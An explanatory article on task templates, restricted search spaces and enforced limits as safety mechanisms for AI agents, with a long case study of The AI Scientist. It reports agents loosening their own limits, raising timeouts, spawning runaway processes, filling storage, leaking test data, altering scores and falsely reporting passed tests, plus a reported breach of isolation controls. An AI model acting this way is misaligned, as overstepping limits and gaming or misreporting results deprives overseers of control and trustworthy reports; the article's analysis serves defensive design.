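# Task templates and constrained search spaces as a safety mechanism for autonomous agents

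## What does it mean to narrow what an agent may change or explore?

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or changing files. Its operator can let it do anything its computer account permits, or can narrow the work beforehand. One way to narrow it is with a *task template*, a prepared piece of work, often code, in which some parts stay fixed and the agent fills in or changes the rest. Another is to restrict the *search space*, the set of candidate solutions that the agent may produce and try. People often choose these limits for convenience, since a small job is easier to check. Whether the limits also make agents safer depends a good deal on what they restrict and how they are enforced.

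### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own only produces text. For it to open a file or run an experiment, another program must repeatedly send it a request, read the reply, carry out the actions specified in the reply and return the result until the task ends. Joshi (2026) calls this program the harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) include in the harness the tools, the memory, the checks on output, the permission rules and the sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the agent's code runs. The model and harness together make up the agent, which Brooker defines in *Agent Safety is a Box* as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

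The model therefore never acts directly. Its reply is, in Joshi's words, "a request, not a decision", and ordinary software can block that request before it leads to any action.

In Andrej Karpathy's small public project *autoresearch* (2026), for example, an agent spends the night trying to improve the code that trains a small language model. The agent edits only one of the three main files, `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and the training loop. `prepare.py` contains fixed constants, the data preparation and the code that scores each trained model, and Karpathy labels it "do not modify". `program.md` contains the agent's instructions, which the human writes. The agent changes `train.py`, trains for five minutes, checks how well the new model predicts text held back from training, keeps or discards the change, and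 repeats. Karpathy expects about a hundred experiments in a night. He gives practical reasons for having a single editable file, namely that it keeps the scope manageable and the changes easy to review.

### Four kinds of limit

The one-file rule and the five-minute rule restrict different things. A limit on *writing* determines which files, settings or lines of code the agent may change.

A limit on *tools* determines which operations the agent may call. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compares coding agents with different sets of tools, one of which includes a command line and read-only browsing but no built-in file editors. An agent with this set can still change files through the command line, so removing the editors takes away some ways of writing without necessarily reducing what the agent can write to. Tool limits can also restrict how the agent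 uses a tool. Brooker's example is a refund policy that allows one refund per order and never more than the purchase price, whatever the agent requests.

A limit on *solutions* restricts the candidates themselves. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) presents Arbor, a research system in which a coordinating agent gives each executor agent one fixed hypothesis to test. The executor chooses how to implement the idea but may not swap in a fundamentally different one. Autoresearch is much looser and lets its agent change the architecture, optimizer and batch size. Two agents that write to the same single file can therefore still have very different search spaces.

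A limit on *resources* caps time, storage or money. Joshi's own harness ends a turn after about 100 steps. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) limits agents' active hours and the number of scored submissions they can make. A supervising program interrupts the session when the time runs out, and exceeding the submission limit ends it.

### What the agent can edit and what it can reach

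The *editable region* is the set of files, settings or lines of code that the agent is able to change, whether or not anyone intended it to. Karpathy intends the agent to change only `train.py`. But he also suggests starting it with all permission checks disabled, and nothing else in the published set-up would stop it from writing to `prepare.py`. The editable region then includes the scoring code in that file.

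The *reachable set* is every state the agent can bring about by some sequence of the actions open to it, and it can be far larger than the editable region suggests. For example, an agent that may edit only `train.py`, but can also run it, can make the program do anything its account permits, which on an ordinary account includes filling a disk or deleting other files.

Sequences of actions matter because one action can make another possible. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, describe a case from Dispach, software that gives each agent a tool for editing its own configuration. One user wanted a new file in the home directory, where the agent could not write. The agent added the directory to its own list of writable locations and then created the file. Someone who checked only the original list would have concluded that the agent could not create the file,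 although it could do so in two steps. Similarly, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that installs an arbitrary package gains every action the package can perform.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to determine whether a user named O'Hara could ever access a certain file. The answer depends on O'Hara's current access, but also on whether O'Hara can change the rule governing access to the file, whether O'Hara can change who may change that rule, and so on through each higher level of control.

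### What keeps a limit in place

A *stated limit*, such as Karpathy's "do not modify", exists only as an instruction to the agent, so it works only to the extent that the agent follows it. *ContextCov* (2026) describes two ways this fails. Sometimes the agent overlooks the rule while producing its output, and sometimes it prioritizes finishing the task or matching the conventions of the surrounding code over the rule.

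Even a limit enforced in code can be weak if the agent is allowed to edit that code. One of Arbor's test tasks has nearly the same layout as autoresearch. The agent may modify only `train.py`, and its instructions forbid touching `prepare.py` or the time budget, but `train.py` itself enforces the 300-second limit. The agent could remove that check by accident while reorganising the training loop, or it could do so on purpose. The AI Scientist, a research system from 2024, became known for trying to extend its own time limit by editing code.

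An *enforced limit* is one that software or hardware applies regardless of what the agent decides. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of these built for coding agents. Network traffic passes through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure, the file system is read-only outside a small workspace, and the agent runs under an account that cannot regain higher privileges. Every program that the agent starts inherits the same restrictions, which addresses the problem that `train.py` raised. The agent encounters each limit only when an operation fails. In *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, the harness stops the agent when it reaches a hard time limit.

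*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a stated limit and an enforced one in the same experiment. The stated limit was a 278-word rules file in the project folder. The enforced limit was a gate, a filter with no model in it, that blocked and logged forbidden requests to a mock online service. Three coding agents met boundaries such as an old route marked "do not use" and a destructive shortcut with a usable access token nearby. Agents tried to cross a boundary in five of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. When there was no gate and a neutral file replaced the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service itself rejected three of those.

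Because of a scripting error, Dhuri's agents never had the rules file without the gate at the boundaries involving the mock service, so the study cannot show whether the file changed their behavior there. All five attempts to cross also came from one agent. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that an agent sometimes tried to cross a boundary despite having been given the rules, and that the gate stopped it when it did.

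*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) suggests that stating limits as advice may be enough when the aim is to improve the agent's work, but that a boundary meant to prevent changes may need to be enforced.

### What counts as hazardous

The harms at issue are mostly undramatic. In mild cases, an agent wastes resources, for instance when a training run exceeds its time limit and occupies a processor that someone else needs.

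False results are worse, because people act on them. A training script that learns from the text reserved for testing will score well without producing a better model. Dhuri recorded a different kind of false result. With the rules file present, Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that the task was complete and all tests passed in 11 of 36 steps in which fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests passed. The agent's own tests did pass, but it had followed a rule in the file that conflicted with Dhuri's reading of the task. Dhuri draws no conclusion about intent.

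In the most extreme cases, an agent causes damage outside its task. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, in which the company's models got past isolation controls and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and systems belonging to third parties.

Agents can do all of this without hostile intent. In Hossain and Mahmud's experiments, when the user had asked only for an outcome, agents loosened limits because that was the shortest route to it. Hossain and Mahmud call this "compliance rather than initiative". The agent in the home-directory case gave its user exactly the file requested, so a safety mechanism that worked only against hostile agents would miss it.

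### The argument for narrowing

The simplest case for narrowing makes no assumption about motives at all. Let A be the set of actions open to the agent, and let R(A) be the reachable set, all the states that some finite sequence of those actions can produce from a given start. Now take some actions away and call the smaller set A′. Every sequence of actions from A′ is also a sequence of actions from A, so

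R(A′) ⊆ R(A).

Removing actions from A to form A′ cannot add reachable states. If H(s) is the harm in state s, the largest value of H over R(A′) therefore cannot exceed the largest value over R(A), so the worst possible outcome cannot get worse. Much of this result's appeal is that it holds regardless of the agent's ability. However, it applies only to the worst case and does not limit how often an agent reaches a harmful state.

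Strictly, the argument that narrowing adds safety covers only enforced limits. A limit that is only stated removes nothing from A. Telling an agent to leave `prepare.py` alone may well change what it does, but the agent can still write to the file, so the reachable set stays the same. A limit inside the editable region is little better, because the agent can restore the missing action by editing the limit.

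The space that remains must also contain less harm than the original space. Narrowing does not improve the worst case if the worst outcome lies in the part left open. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, notes that policies controlling which files an agent may create, change or delete cannot prevent all unintended edits inside a permitted file, such as an altered function signature. Gertler and colleagues similarly observe that a correctly sandboxed process can still destroy things within its own workspace. In the training case, an agent may be able to make the script learn from the test text by editing only `train.py`.

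Both requirements have a long history in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege* holds that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job needs, primarily because this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They also preferred listing what is allowed to listing what is forbidden, so that anything nobody thought about is forbidden by default. They recognized that the limits themselves need protection. In their basic example, a hardware register fixes which part of memory a program may use. Only a supervisor program may set the register, because if any program could load it with any value, "there would be no protection".

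Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job needs. This is easy to know in Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, where a reservation clerk has to make and cancel bookings but doesn't need to print passenger lists. Limits are harder to set for an agent that is meant to improve a training script, because nobody knows beforehand which change will help. Brooker argues more generally that people want agents because they can make progress without a human thinking through every case in advance. Whoever sets the limits has to guess before the work begins where the improvement will come from.

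## How do task templates and restricted search spaces work?

In FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2023, people wrote nearly all of a program and left a language model to write the one function they expected to matter most. Later systems opened up more to change, including marked blocks of code in AlphaEvolve, a whole training script in autoresearch, and the design of agents themselves in AFlow and ADAS. Safety depends partly on which parts the agent can change. If it can edit the program that computes the score or the code that sets the time limit, it can get a good result without doing good work.

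### FunSearch: one free function

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied FunSearch to the *cap set problem* in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The problem is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid such that no three lie on a line. Every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and coordinates are added modulo 3, so 2 + 1 gives 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their coordinates add up to 0 in every position. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only for up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions the search space is around 3^1600 in size, far too large to search exhaustively.

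The template has three parts, and the model writes only one of them, a function called `priority` that takes a point and returns a number. The other two are fixed. The `solve` loop starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line with two points already in the set. The `evaluate` function scores the finished set by its size.

In two dimensions the grid is 3 by 3, small enough to work through by hand. Suppose `priority` ranks the nine points in dictionary order, with (0,0) first and (2,2) last. The loop then goes through them like this:

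| Point | What the loop does |
|---|---|
| (0,0) | takes it |
| (0,1) | takes it |
| (0,2) | skips it: line with (0,0) and (0,1) |
| (1,0) | takes it |
| (1,1) | takes it |
| (1,2) | skips it: line with (1,0) and (1,1) |
| (2,0) | skips it: line with (0,0) and (1,0) |
| (2,1) | skips it: line with (0,1) and (1,1) |
| (2,2) | skips it: line with (0,0) and (1,1) |

The result is a valid set of four points, and no valid set has five. The grid has three parallel lines in each of four directions, and any two points share exactly one line. If five points had no three on a line, they would have to split 2, 2 and 1 across the parallel lines in every direction. Each direction would then have two pairs of points that share a line, making eight pairs in all, but five points form ten pairs.

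Every ordering gives four points on this grid, so the model has nothing to improve in this smallest case. Three chosen points form three pairs, and each pair rules out one further point. That leaves three of the nine points available, so the loop always finds a fourth.

In larger grids the order matters. Dictionary order always selects the points containing only 0s and 1s, because any point with a 2 completes a line with two earlier points, found by replacing all its 2s with 0s or all of them with 1s. In eight dimensions this gives 2^8 = 256 points. FunSearch found a `priority` function that gives 512, more than any previously known set.

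The loop skips every point that would complete a line, so as long as the loop itself is correct, it produces a valid set whatever numbers `priority` returns. The set's validity therefore doesn't depend on how capable or careful the model is, though a bad function can make the set smaller.

However, the guarantee covers only the set, not the code. Nothing in the loop stops `priority` from running forever or filling the memory while it computes a number. FunSearch runs programs in separate evaluator processes under time and memory limits, and discards any program that exceeds them. Whether the function could do other things, such as write to files, depends on the permissions of those processes.

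In each round of the search, FunSearch picks two earlier versions of `priority` from a database, favoring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. The model writes the next version, an evaluator scores it, and the database stores it if it works. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, the database keeps several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it discards the worse half of the populations and restarts each discarded one from a good program in a surviving population. Romera-Paredes and colleagues sampled on the order of a million programs from the model, typically with 150 evaluators running in parallel. Only four of 140 runs in eight dimensions reached 512 points.

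The same arrangement works for problems that don't involve grids. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few equal-sized bins as possible. The model writes a function that scores the bins for each new item, and fixed code puts the item in the highest-scoring bin.

### AlphaEvolve: marked blocks of code

Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a broader system that also combines evolutionary search with a language model that writes code. The system became a product that any Google Cloud customer can run on their own code in July 2026, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that the user supplies a plain-language description of the problem, a typically naive initial program, and an evaluation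 function. AlphaEvolve evaluates every candidate program with this function, which it cannot modify.

The user marks the part of the program that the model may rewrite with a comment line before and after it. In Google Cloud's tutorial, the task is to pack circles into a square without overlaps and maximize the sum of their radii. The editable block includes the code that positions the circles and a helper function that grows each circle until it touches a neighbor or the border. The evaluation function and the overlap checks are outside the block.

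This changes how the template keeps invalid solutions out. In FunSearch's cap set program, the fixed loop builds the set, so the set is always valid. In the circle program, the model can rewrite the helper that keeps the circles apart, so a candidate may contain overlapping circles that the fixed checks have to catch. The model can try any packing method, but only the checks ensure that the result is valid.

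A block can also contain just one function, as in FunSearch. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve in algebraic geometry to search for a function that ranks singularities, the points where a shape fails to be smooth. The block contains only this function, which takes a fixed list of numbers describing the singularity and returns a rank. Fixed code runs the simulation, computes the list and scores the outcome. The paper warns that AlphaEvolve "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness", so a badly chosen score is still a problem even when the scoring code is frozen.

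A task template can set what the model sees separately from what it may edit. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists a setting that adds the surrounding fixed code to the model's prompt. Google recommends it for complex structural changes, but by default the prompt contains only the editable block, to save space.

AlphaEvolve runs the tutorial's candidates in a sandbox. A user can cap the candidates' running time in the evaluator, which is outside the code the model edits.

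### Autoresearch: a whole training script

In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent may change anything in `train.py` but is supposed to leave `prepare.py` unchanged. How much protection this provides depends on what each file does when the program runs. The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), an outside guide to the code as of late March 2026, explains this in detail.

The time limit is weak because the loop that enforces it is in the editable `train.py`, while `prepare.py` contains only the number of seconds.

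The score has a similar weakness. After training, `train.py` calls the scoring function in `prepare.py` and prints the result. The agent reads the result from a log, copies it into a results table, and keeps or reverts its change according to the rules in `program.md`. If an edit to `train.py` accidentally made it print the wrong number, the agent would copy that number straight into the table.

People who adapted autoresearch to other problems moved some of these jobs out of the editable file. In *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation*, Lekavičius, Kömürcü and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a program that finds solar panels in images taken from above. The agents could start training only through a wrapper, a separate program that enforced a one-hour limit and printed the results in a standard format. They could not edit the evaluator.

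Lekavičius and colleagues also narrowed the search by fixing the neural network's architecture. The agent could still change how the network learned, for instance the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and how the program altered training images for variety. They describe the remaining search as close to *hyperparameter search*, the tuning of a program's settings, except that the agent proposes edits to the code, so nobody has to list the options beforehand.

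*Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), which applies the method to transmission power in mobile networks, adds a check on the evaluator file. At every iteration, the system verifies the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. This check can reveal an edit before anyone relies on the resulting score, but it cannot prevent the edit. The evaluator also gives the trained model ten seconds to produce all its answers. Without this limit, an agent could submit a program that works out each test case from scratch instead of a model that has learned how to solve them.

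An agent that repeatedly sees the same test score can end up fitting its changes to that test. To guard against this, Arbor, the research system in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, keeps a second, held-out evaluation. When a change looks promising, a merge tool runs the held-out evaluation in a fresh copy of the code and accepts the change only if it beats the current best. The agents that write the changes are instructed never to run this evaluation themselves.

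### AFlow and ADAS: searching for better agents

In all these designs, the agent changes some other program while its own workflow stays the same. AFlow and ADAS instead search over workflows.

A *workflow* here is a program that calls a language model several times and determines what happens to each answer. In *AFlow* (2025), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues supply a set of *operators*, ready-made steps such as reviewing and revising an answer, or generating several answers and choosing among them. They also fix the settings of the model calls, including the output format. The search can change the prompts and the code that connects the steps.

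AFlow keeps a tree of the workflows it has tried. In each round it selects an earlier workflow, usually a high-scoring one, and has a language model modify it. It then runs the new version on validation questions and records the score and what the change did. A fixed program scores the answers, and the outer search program limits the number of rounds.

Operators can narrow a search a great deal. Five operators, for example, allow only 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 simple chains of up to three steps. But the prompts are free text, which adds far more possibilities than the order of the steps does, so a reviewer who approved every operator would still not know what instructions the model receives in a finished workflow.

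ADAS, short for *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), has no required set of parts. Its *meta agent*, an agent that designs other agents, starts with a short framework of basic functions, such as one for calling a language model, and an archive of a few known designs. It reads the archive, writes a new agent as a Python function, and reviews its own draft. A fixed program then scores the agent on validation tasks, and the agent joins the archive with its score. Since Python can express any computation, the search space in principle contains every possible workflow, including any that AFlow could build.

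This makes the template a much weaker safeguard than FunSearch's. In FunSearch, the model's function returns a number and the loop does the rest. In ADAS the function is the agent, so the model's code determines how often to call a language model, what to do with the data and when to finish. The search program can cap the number of designs it tries, but only the environment in which the function runs can limit what a single design does while it runs.

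One of Arbor's test tasks is narrower. In it, an agent improves a second agent that answers questions by searching the web. The first agent may rewrite the second agent's prompts, the sequence of its steps and the code that interprets the model's replies. The questions, the reference answers, the grading, and the names and input formats of the two browsing tools stay fixed.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, note that systems that search over workflows still leave much of each agent's harness fixed, including its sandboxed tools and the checks it runs before finishing. Newer systems rewrite the harness as well. For these, Shah and Kathrotia advise locking the grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox, so that the search cannot raise its score by changing the evaluator or making up the logs.

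### LEASH: small steps for everyday work

Most office work has no single score to maximize, so a template for it has to take another form. In *Agents on a LEASH*, Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026) built one for agents that operate a web browser. Their example is the first screening of papers submitted to the *Journal of AI Research*. Someone has to log in to the journal's website, open each new submission and check that the paper is a PDF in the journal's format, that the listed authors match those on the paper, and that the submitter has answered the required questions.

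Michelson and colleagues divide this job into *micro-tasks* instead of giving the agent all of it in one prompt. Each micro-task consists of a check, an action and another check. To enter a username, the agent confirms that the page has a username box, types the name, and then reads the box to confirm that it contains the right name. If the agent is on the wrong page, the first check fails. If it types the name into the password box, the second check fails because the username box is empty.

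A LEASH program arranges micro-tasks in a sequence, with conditions and loops where necessary. The only kind of loop its grammar allows goes through a collection of items one by one, so the number of submissions limits the number of steps. The grammar contains no time limit, however, so a single step could still hang.

LEASH's checks are less certain than the one in FunSearch's loop. FunSearch adds up coordinates, which always gives the right answer. LEASH relies on a language model to recognize the username box, so the agent can cope when the website changes but sometimes makes mistakes. If 2% of actions go wrong and the check afterwards misses 10% of those errors, 0.2% of actions go wrong unnoticed. The real figure could be higher, because a confusing page may mislead the model in the same way when it acts and when it checks.

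A check after the action also comes too late if nobody can undo it. The worst case Michelson and colleagues describe is an agent accidentally clicking "Reject" on a paper. Their program contains no micro-task for rejecting papers. The agent writes its judgment and reasons in a spreadsheet, and a person confirms the judgment and takes the next step. However, the job requires a login with elevated credentials, so the protection comes from the list of steps, not the account. An agent that mistook one button for another could still click the wrong one.

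The agent has run on the journal's live site since October 2025, and human reviewers checked its first 91 decisions. Some of the mistakes came from the part of the task that the template did not constrain. The prompt told the agent to check only whether submitters had answered the questions, not to judge the answers. In several cases it judged them anyway, including one in which it marked down a submitter for not explaining how the paper differed from earlier ones.

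Michelson and colleagues also compared LEASH with Comet, Perplexity's commercial browser agent, which received the whole job in one prompt. They ran both on a private copy of the site with five sample papers. LEASH assessed all five correctly in each of three runs. Comet did so in one run, scored 60% in another and did not finish the third. As Michelson and colleagues say, this is more an illustration than a measurement, because it covers only five papers and one task.

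### Why designers use templates

Michelson and colleagues say the most important problem with prompts that describe a whole job is that they can lead to unintended and possibly dangerous actions. The designers of the research systems mostly had other reasons for using templates and restricted search spaces.

The first is efficiency. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that a fixed skeleton improved results overall, though they acknowledge that it may rule out some programs. Without a skeleton, the model also has to rewrite structures that people already know, and a mistake in any of them can break the whole program. Suppose a program has ten parts and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the model writes all ten, the program works about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If it writes only one, and people have written the other nine correctly, the program works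 90% of the time, which saves a great deal of computing over a million attempts.

Designers also need scores they can trust. Nobody can read a million programs, so the score alone determines which ones survive. Google Cloud's tutorial calls the separation between the editable block and the scoring code "the whole trick". Karpathy fixes the training time at five minutes so that experiments stay comparable even when the agent changes the model's size. The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* says that an agent able to change the evaluation, the data or the timing could "improve" its result by changing the benchmark.

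Errors can still occur when the scorer is out of the agent's reach. In the solar-panel experiments, each campaign rejected 14 to 21 of its 24 trials, and many of the later changes that were kept improved the score by only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lekavičius and colleagues tested each change with a single random seed and acknowledge that ordinary variation between runs could account for gains that small. The power-control study addressed this problem by measuring how much the score varied across identical runs and keeping only improvements larger than that variation.

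These choices provide limited safety. A scorer that the agent cannot edit prevents one kind of false result, and a time limit outside the editable code stops a program that would otherwise keep running. But a template designed to produce good scores doesn't necessarily restrict what a candidate program does to the rest of the computer. For example, FunSearch's loop would accept a `priority` function that deleted files, as long as it returned numbers.

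| Design | What is fixed | What is free | Who scores the result | Where the time limit sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | The loop that builds the solution, and the scoring code | One function | A fixed function, run by separate evaluators | In the evaluators |
| AlphaEvolve | All code outside the marked block | All code inside it | The user's evaluation function | Outside the block, if the user sets one |
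| Autoresearch | `prepare.py`, by instruction only | All of `train.py` | A function in `prepare.py`, but `train.py` calls it and prints the score | The number is in `prepare.py`, the loop that obeys it in `train.py` |
| AFlow | The operators and the settings of the model calls | The prompts and the code connecting the steps | A fixed program, on validation questions | The search program caps the number of rounds |
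| ADAS | A short framework and the validation tasks | The agent's entire code | A fixed program, on validation tasks | The search program caps the number of designs |
| LEASH | The order of the micro-tasks and the checks around them | How the model carries out each step | A check after each action, then a person | No clock in the grammar; the list of items bounds the number of steps |

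## What happened when The AI Scientist hit its time limit?

In autoresearch, the agent edits the file containing the loop that enforces the time limit. The best-known case of an agent changing a time limit comes from an earlier system with a similar layout, The AI Scientist, which runs small machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released it in August 2024, working with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. When some experiments ran past their two-hour limit, the agent tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiments faster. People have since disagreed about how alarming this was, partly because it is unclear which timer the agent changed.

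### A human-written script that the agent rewrites

Each run of *The AI Scientist* (2024) starts from a template, which is a small working experiment. It includes a script that trains a model and records the results, a plotting script, and a blank paper to fill in. Lu, Lu and colleagues used three templates. One trains diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, on simple two-dimensional shapes. Another trains small language models on text such as Shakespeare's works. The third is for studying *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to get unseen examples right long after it has learned its training examples.

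A language model reads the script, `experiment.py`, and proposes research ideas. It rates each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility, and drops any that are too similar to papers it finds through an academic search engine. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, then edits the script to carry out the idea. The harness runs the script and returns the results to Aider, which plans the next experiment. Finally, the system writes a paper, and another model reviews it. Each paper costs about $10 to $15.

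The harness allows up to five experiments per idea and stops each run after two hours. If a run fails or takes too long, Aider gets up to four attempts to repair the code. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the same numbers for this version, which it compares with a later one that needs no human-written template. If each of the five experiments needed five runs, the first plus one after each repair, and every run lasted the full two hours, a single idea would take 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 hours.

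The harness sends a timeout back to Aider as an error to fix, just as it does when the script crashes, which helps explain what happened next. Aider's instructions, which Lu and colleagues print, include the number of runs available, the baseline results and the exact command that will start the script, but no time limit. Unless the script itself contained a timer, the agent had no sign of the limit until a run hit it.

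### The four mishaps

Lu and colleagues report that in some cases, when experiments exceeded the time limit, the agent tried to extend the limit "arbitrarily" instead of shortening the run. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior, reproduces one of these edits, which raises the limit from two hours to four. Sakana AI's screenshot of the edit also shows part of the agent's plan, in which the agent noted that the run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposed increasing the limit or adding a way to handle timeouts. None of these accounts reports that an experiment ran longer as a result.

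In another run, the agent added a line that made the experiment script start itself again. Each copy started another, so the number of Python processes kept growing until a person stepped in. In the authors' 2026 account, the script kept calling itself and crashed. Both accounts could be true, since a crash would not necessarily end every copy.

According to the agent's note, this edit was meant to start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished, which the harness already did. Aider's instructions may have caused the confusion. They state that "we will run the command" after each change, but then require, in capital letters, that the proposed change use this command format. An agent could easily conclude that the change itself should run the command. If the two-hour timer stopped only the process the harness started, the later copies would have kept running.

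In the third mishap, the agent edited a script to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model in training, after every update, and the checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte of storage. People save checkpoints so that they can resume training after an interruption, but they normally save them much less often. A time limit offers little protection against this, because an ordinary solid-state drive can write a terabyte in two hours, at about 140 megabytes a second.

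The agent also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries. Lu and colleagues don't name the libraries or report any damage from them, but they consider the imports a further safety concern. A library is code that someone else wrote, and it runs with the same permissions as the script that imports it. In a 2024 Japanese walkthrough, *AI Scientist 実際に動かした中身の解説*, a user reports that the agent installed one new library after another during experiments, so the user advises running the system in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

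It is unknown how often any of this happened. The published results cover 12 combinations of template and language model, with 616 ideas in total, 317 of which got through the experiment stage. However, Lu and colleagues say only that the mishaps happened "in one run", "in another run" or "in some cases". They don't identify the models involved or say whether the mishaps occurred in these final runs or earlier in development.

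### Which timer did the agent change?

Sakana AI announced that the system had been "modifying and launching its own execution script" and had tried to "modify its own code". Ars Technica's *Research AI model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime* (2024) used similar language and described the experiment file as the one that "controls how the system operates". A reader could easily conclude that the agent had rewritten the harness. That would be *harness tampering*, an edit to the harness that breaks a rule for honest running, scoring or recording.

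A commenter who read the released code soon afterwards argued online that the agent had not changed the two-hour limit set by the harness. The harness is a separate file from `experiment.py`, the script the agent edits, and the edit in the screenshot is to `experiment.py`. On this view, the agent changed part of an experiment that its operators had asked it to change, and it had no known instruction to leave the timer alone.

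The papers support much of this argument. Lu and colleagues place the relaunching code in "the experiment file", and the printed instructions contain no rule about timers. Yamada and colleagues print the complete script for the diffusion template, which records how long training takes but does not stop it when time runs out. The system had a two-hour limit, so something outside this script must have applied it.

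In the released version, the edit would have had no effect, because the harness would still have stopped the run after two hours, whatever time limit the agent wrote in the script.

But the screenshot shows a time limit inside the experiment script, while the released templates contain only similar code that measures elapsed time. Perhaps an early template included a limit that the researchers later moved to the harness. The agent may also have added the limit itself in an earlier edit and was now raising it. A match between the screenshots and the released experiment logs might have settled the question, but the commenter could not find one.

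What the change shows about the agent depends on who wrote the timer. If people wrote it, the agent loosened a limit they had set, even if they had left it in a file the agent could edit. If the agent wrote it, the agent changed a number it had chosen itself, although it was still trying to get past the limit that had stopped its run. Lu and colleagues refer to "our imposed time limits", which seems to suggest that people wrote the timer. But the phrase could also refer to the harness's limit, which could have produced the timeout error in either case.

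The later account, which the AI Scientist team gave to Dharna and colleagues for *AI Finds A Way*, doesn't resolve this. It closely repeats the 2024 announcement, including the phrase about the system's "own execution script", and it isn't independent, because Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers. It also describes the agent as working in a "controlled sandbox", whereas the 2024 paper says the implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing". The 2024 description is probably more accurate, because it dates from the time of the events and a strict sandbox would have made it harder for a script to multiply its processes or fill a terabyte of storage.

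The evidence shows that the agent responded to a timeout by raising a limit in a file it had permission to edit, but not that it changed the harness or disobeyed an instruction. An early template may have contained a comment telling the agent to leave the timer alone, but that version is not public.

People also disagree about the agent's motive. In 2026 the authors called these attempts "sneaky", but the agent stated its plan openly, and the plan looks like ordinary debugging. Another participant in the online discussion compared the agent to a junior engineer who makes a failing test pass by changing the test, without understanding what the test was for. This person still found the behavior concerning, since a barrier no longer protects anything once an agent removes it, even by mistake.

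### What the template left open

The template did narrow the topic of research. The system was instructed to propose ideas it could investigate with the code provided, and not to expect other resources or datasets. A run that started from the diffusion template produced papers about diffusion models.

The template did not limit what the script could do when it ran. The agent could rewrite any line of `experiment.py`, and the harness then ran the file as an ordinary program with very little sandboxing. Even if the agent could edit only that one file, running it could fill the disk or start an ever-growing number of processes. The agent could cause any of the four mishaps without leaving its assigned topic. For example, any experiment that trains a model can save too many checkpoints.

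FunSearch's template left much less code open to editing, because fixed code built and scored each solution. In The AI Scientist, the same script trains the model and measures how well the training worked. The diffusion script that Yamada and colleagues include in their paper calculates test scores and writes them to the results file, so an edit to the experiment can also change the measurement.

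Lu and colleagues found that the agent sometimes changed a metric and then compared the new score with the old baseline as though both measured the same thing. With the language-model template, a few ideas accidentally let the model see some of the text it was supposed to predict, which improved the score without producing a better model. Lu and colleagues advise checking the code by hand before trusting the results.

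Even FunSearch's much narrower template did not prevent every problem. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some candidate programs altered their own inputs or shared variables. One found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. Novikov thinks such problems are particularly likely when a model is asked for code that will then run, probably more so than when it is asked for a more restricted kind of object.

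The AI Scientist's freedom to rewrite its script was sometimes useful. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template, and the agent fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. It also made plots very different from those in the template, including some that showed how the weights in a new diffusion algorithm changed over the denoising steps.

### Safeguards and severity

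Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing, with a container, a limit on storage, and no internet access except to the academic search engine. The storage limit would have stopped the checkpoints well before they reached a terabyte. Without open internet access, the agent could not have downloaded new libraries, though it could still have imported installed ones. The container would have kept the relaunching script away from other programs and made its copies easy to remove, but it would also have needed a limit on processes or memory to stop them from multiplying.

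The recommendations don't cover where the timer should be. A container can isolate a long-running experiment from the rest of the computer, but the experiment will still occupy a processor until something stops it.

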